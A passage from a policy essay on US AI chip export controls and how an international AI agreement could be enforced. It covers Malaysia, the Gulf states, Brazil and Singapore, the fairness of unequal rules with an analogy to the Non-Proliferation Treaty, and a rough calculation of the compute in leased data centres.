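But Washington was asking for much less than it had asked of Pakistan. Malaysia only had to give up some customers, and American ones might replace them. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift toward American cloud companies, which the license requirement exempts. But President Trump has threatened a "tremendous tax" on those companies' foreign data centers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chip diplomacy* (2026).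 If he imposes it, the five countries will have less reason to cooperate, since they could lose Chinese customers without gaining American ones. The first real evidence of compliance will come when the rule's grace period ends in February 2027.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are harder to classify because they have cheap energy and plenty of money but import their AI chips. The Emirates announced plans in 2025 for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The United States already required licenses for advanced chips going to most Middle Eastern countries before the November rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

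Washington has used these licenses to influence Gulf companies. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments while seeking closer ties with American suppliers. No formal sanction was necessary, because G42 wanted future chips more than Huawei's equipment. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

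The Gulf states could gain more bargaining power as their data centers grow. Suppose American companies ran a fifth of their AI services from Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates then broke an AI agreement. Closing those data centers would disrupt service to the companies' own customers, and building replacements could take years where electricity is scarce. Hosting alone would then make the Emirates a central state. Washington could still refuse to replace aging chips, but this would take several years to have its full effect. American military bases in the region would give both governments more reason to avoid a dispute.

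### Enforcing an agreement mainly against weaker states

Even if sanctions work well on peripheral states, they may miss the most dangerous violations. The United States and China seem to have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement enforced only against other states would leave the two most able to build a dangerous system free to try. American chip policy in 2026 had some of the same imbalance. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on selling chips like the H200 to China, which has several leading AI laboratories. In November it imposed case-by-case review on companies in Brazil, which has no leading laboratory and whose companies had needed no license before. Brazil can still apply for better chips than China can get.

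Members of such an agreement could also stop believing that they ought to obey it. The Jakarta Post's editorial complained that the November rule could make Indonesia "collateral damage" in a contest it has little control over. A Brazilian software association said in Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA para chips* (2026) that the exemption for American companies could put local ones at a disadvantage. Singapore's government said in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*. The government later complained that American authorities had done little to help its investigation of chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

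This resentment matters because enforcement relies on local officials. Malaysian customs officers can trace a missing shipment of chips much more easily than American ones. A government that thinks the rules are unfair could formally comply but investigate slowly, and outsiders would struggle to prove the delay was deliberate.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that an unequal agreement can last. It allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members, yet nearly every country has joined. The others got benefits in return, including access to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbors would not build weapons. The United States weakened this bargain in 2008, when it persuaded other suppliers to let India buy civilian nuclear technology even though India had never signed the treaty. An AI agreement would have a further advantage over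 the November rule because its members would have consented to it. But that consent might not last long if the agreement punished Indonesia for a rented data center and excused a larger violation in Texas or Shanghai.

The best reply to both objections is that a powerful violator may need a weaker country's data centers. A tenth of the Malaysian capacity said to serve Chinese customers, or 70 megawatts, could run 50,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling. At a fifth of their rated speed, those chips could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, in a little over a day. A Chinese laboratory that lost access to them would have to use chips in China, where good ones are scarcer and the government would find it harder to deny knowing about the training run.

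Closing this route would do much less to restrain an American laboratory, which has most of its computing power at home. An agreement could reduce the imbalance a little by treating every data center in a host country alike. The November rule does this only in part. WilmerHale points out that the rule's limit on serving Chinese companies also applies to data centers that American companies run. But American companies can still bring chips into Malaysia without a license if their suppliers send BIS a monthly report on each shipment. Under an AI agreement, those reports could go to an inspectorate that included Chinese and Malaysian officials.
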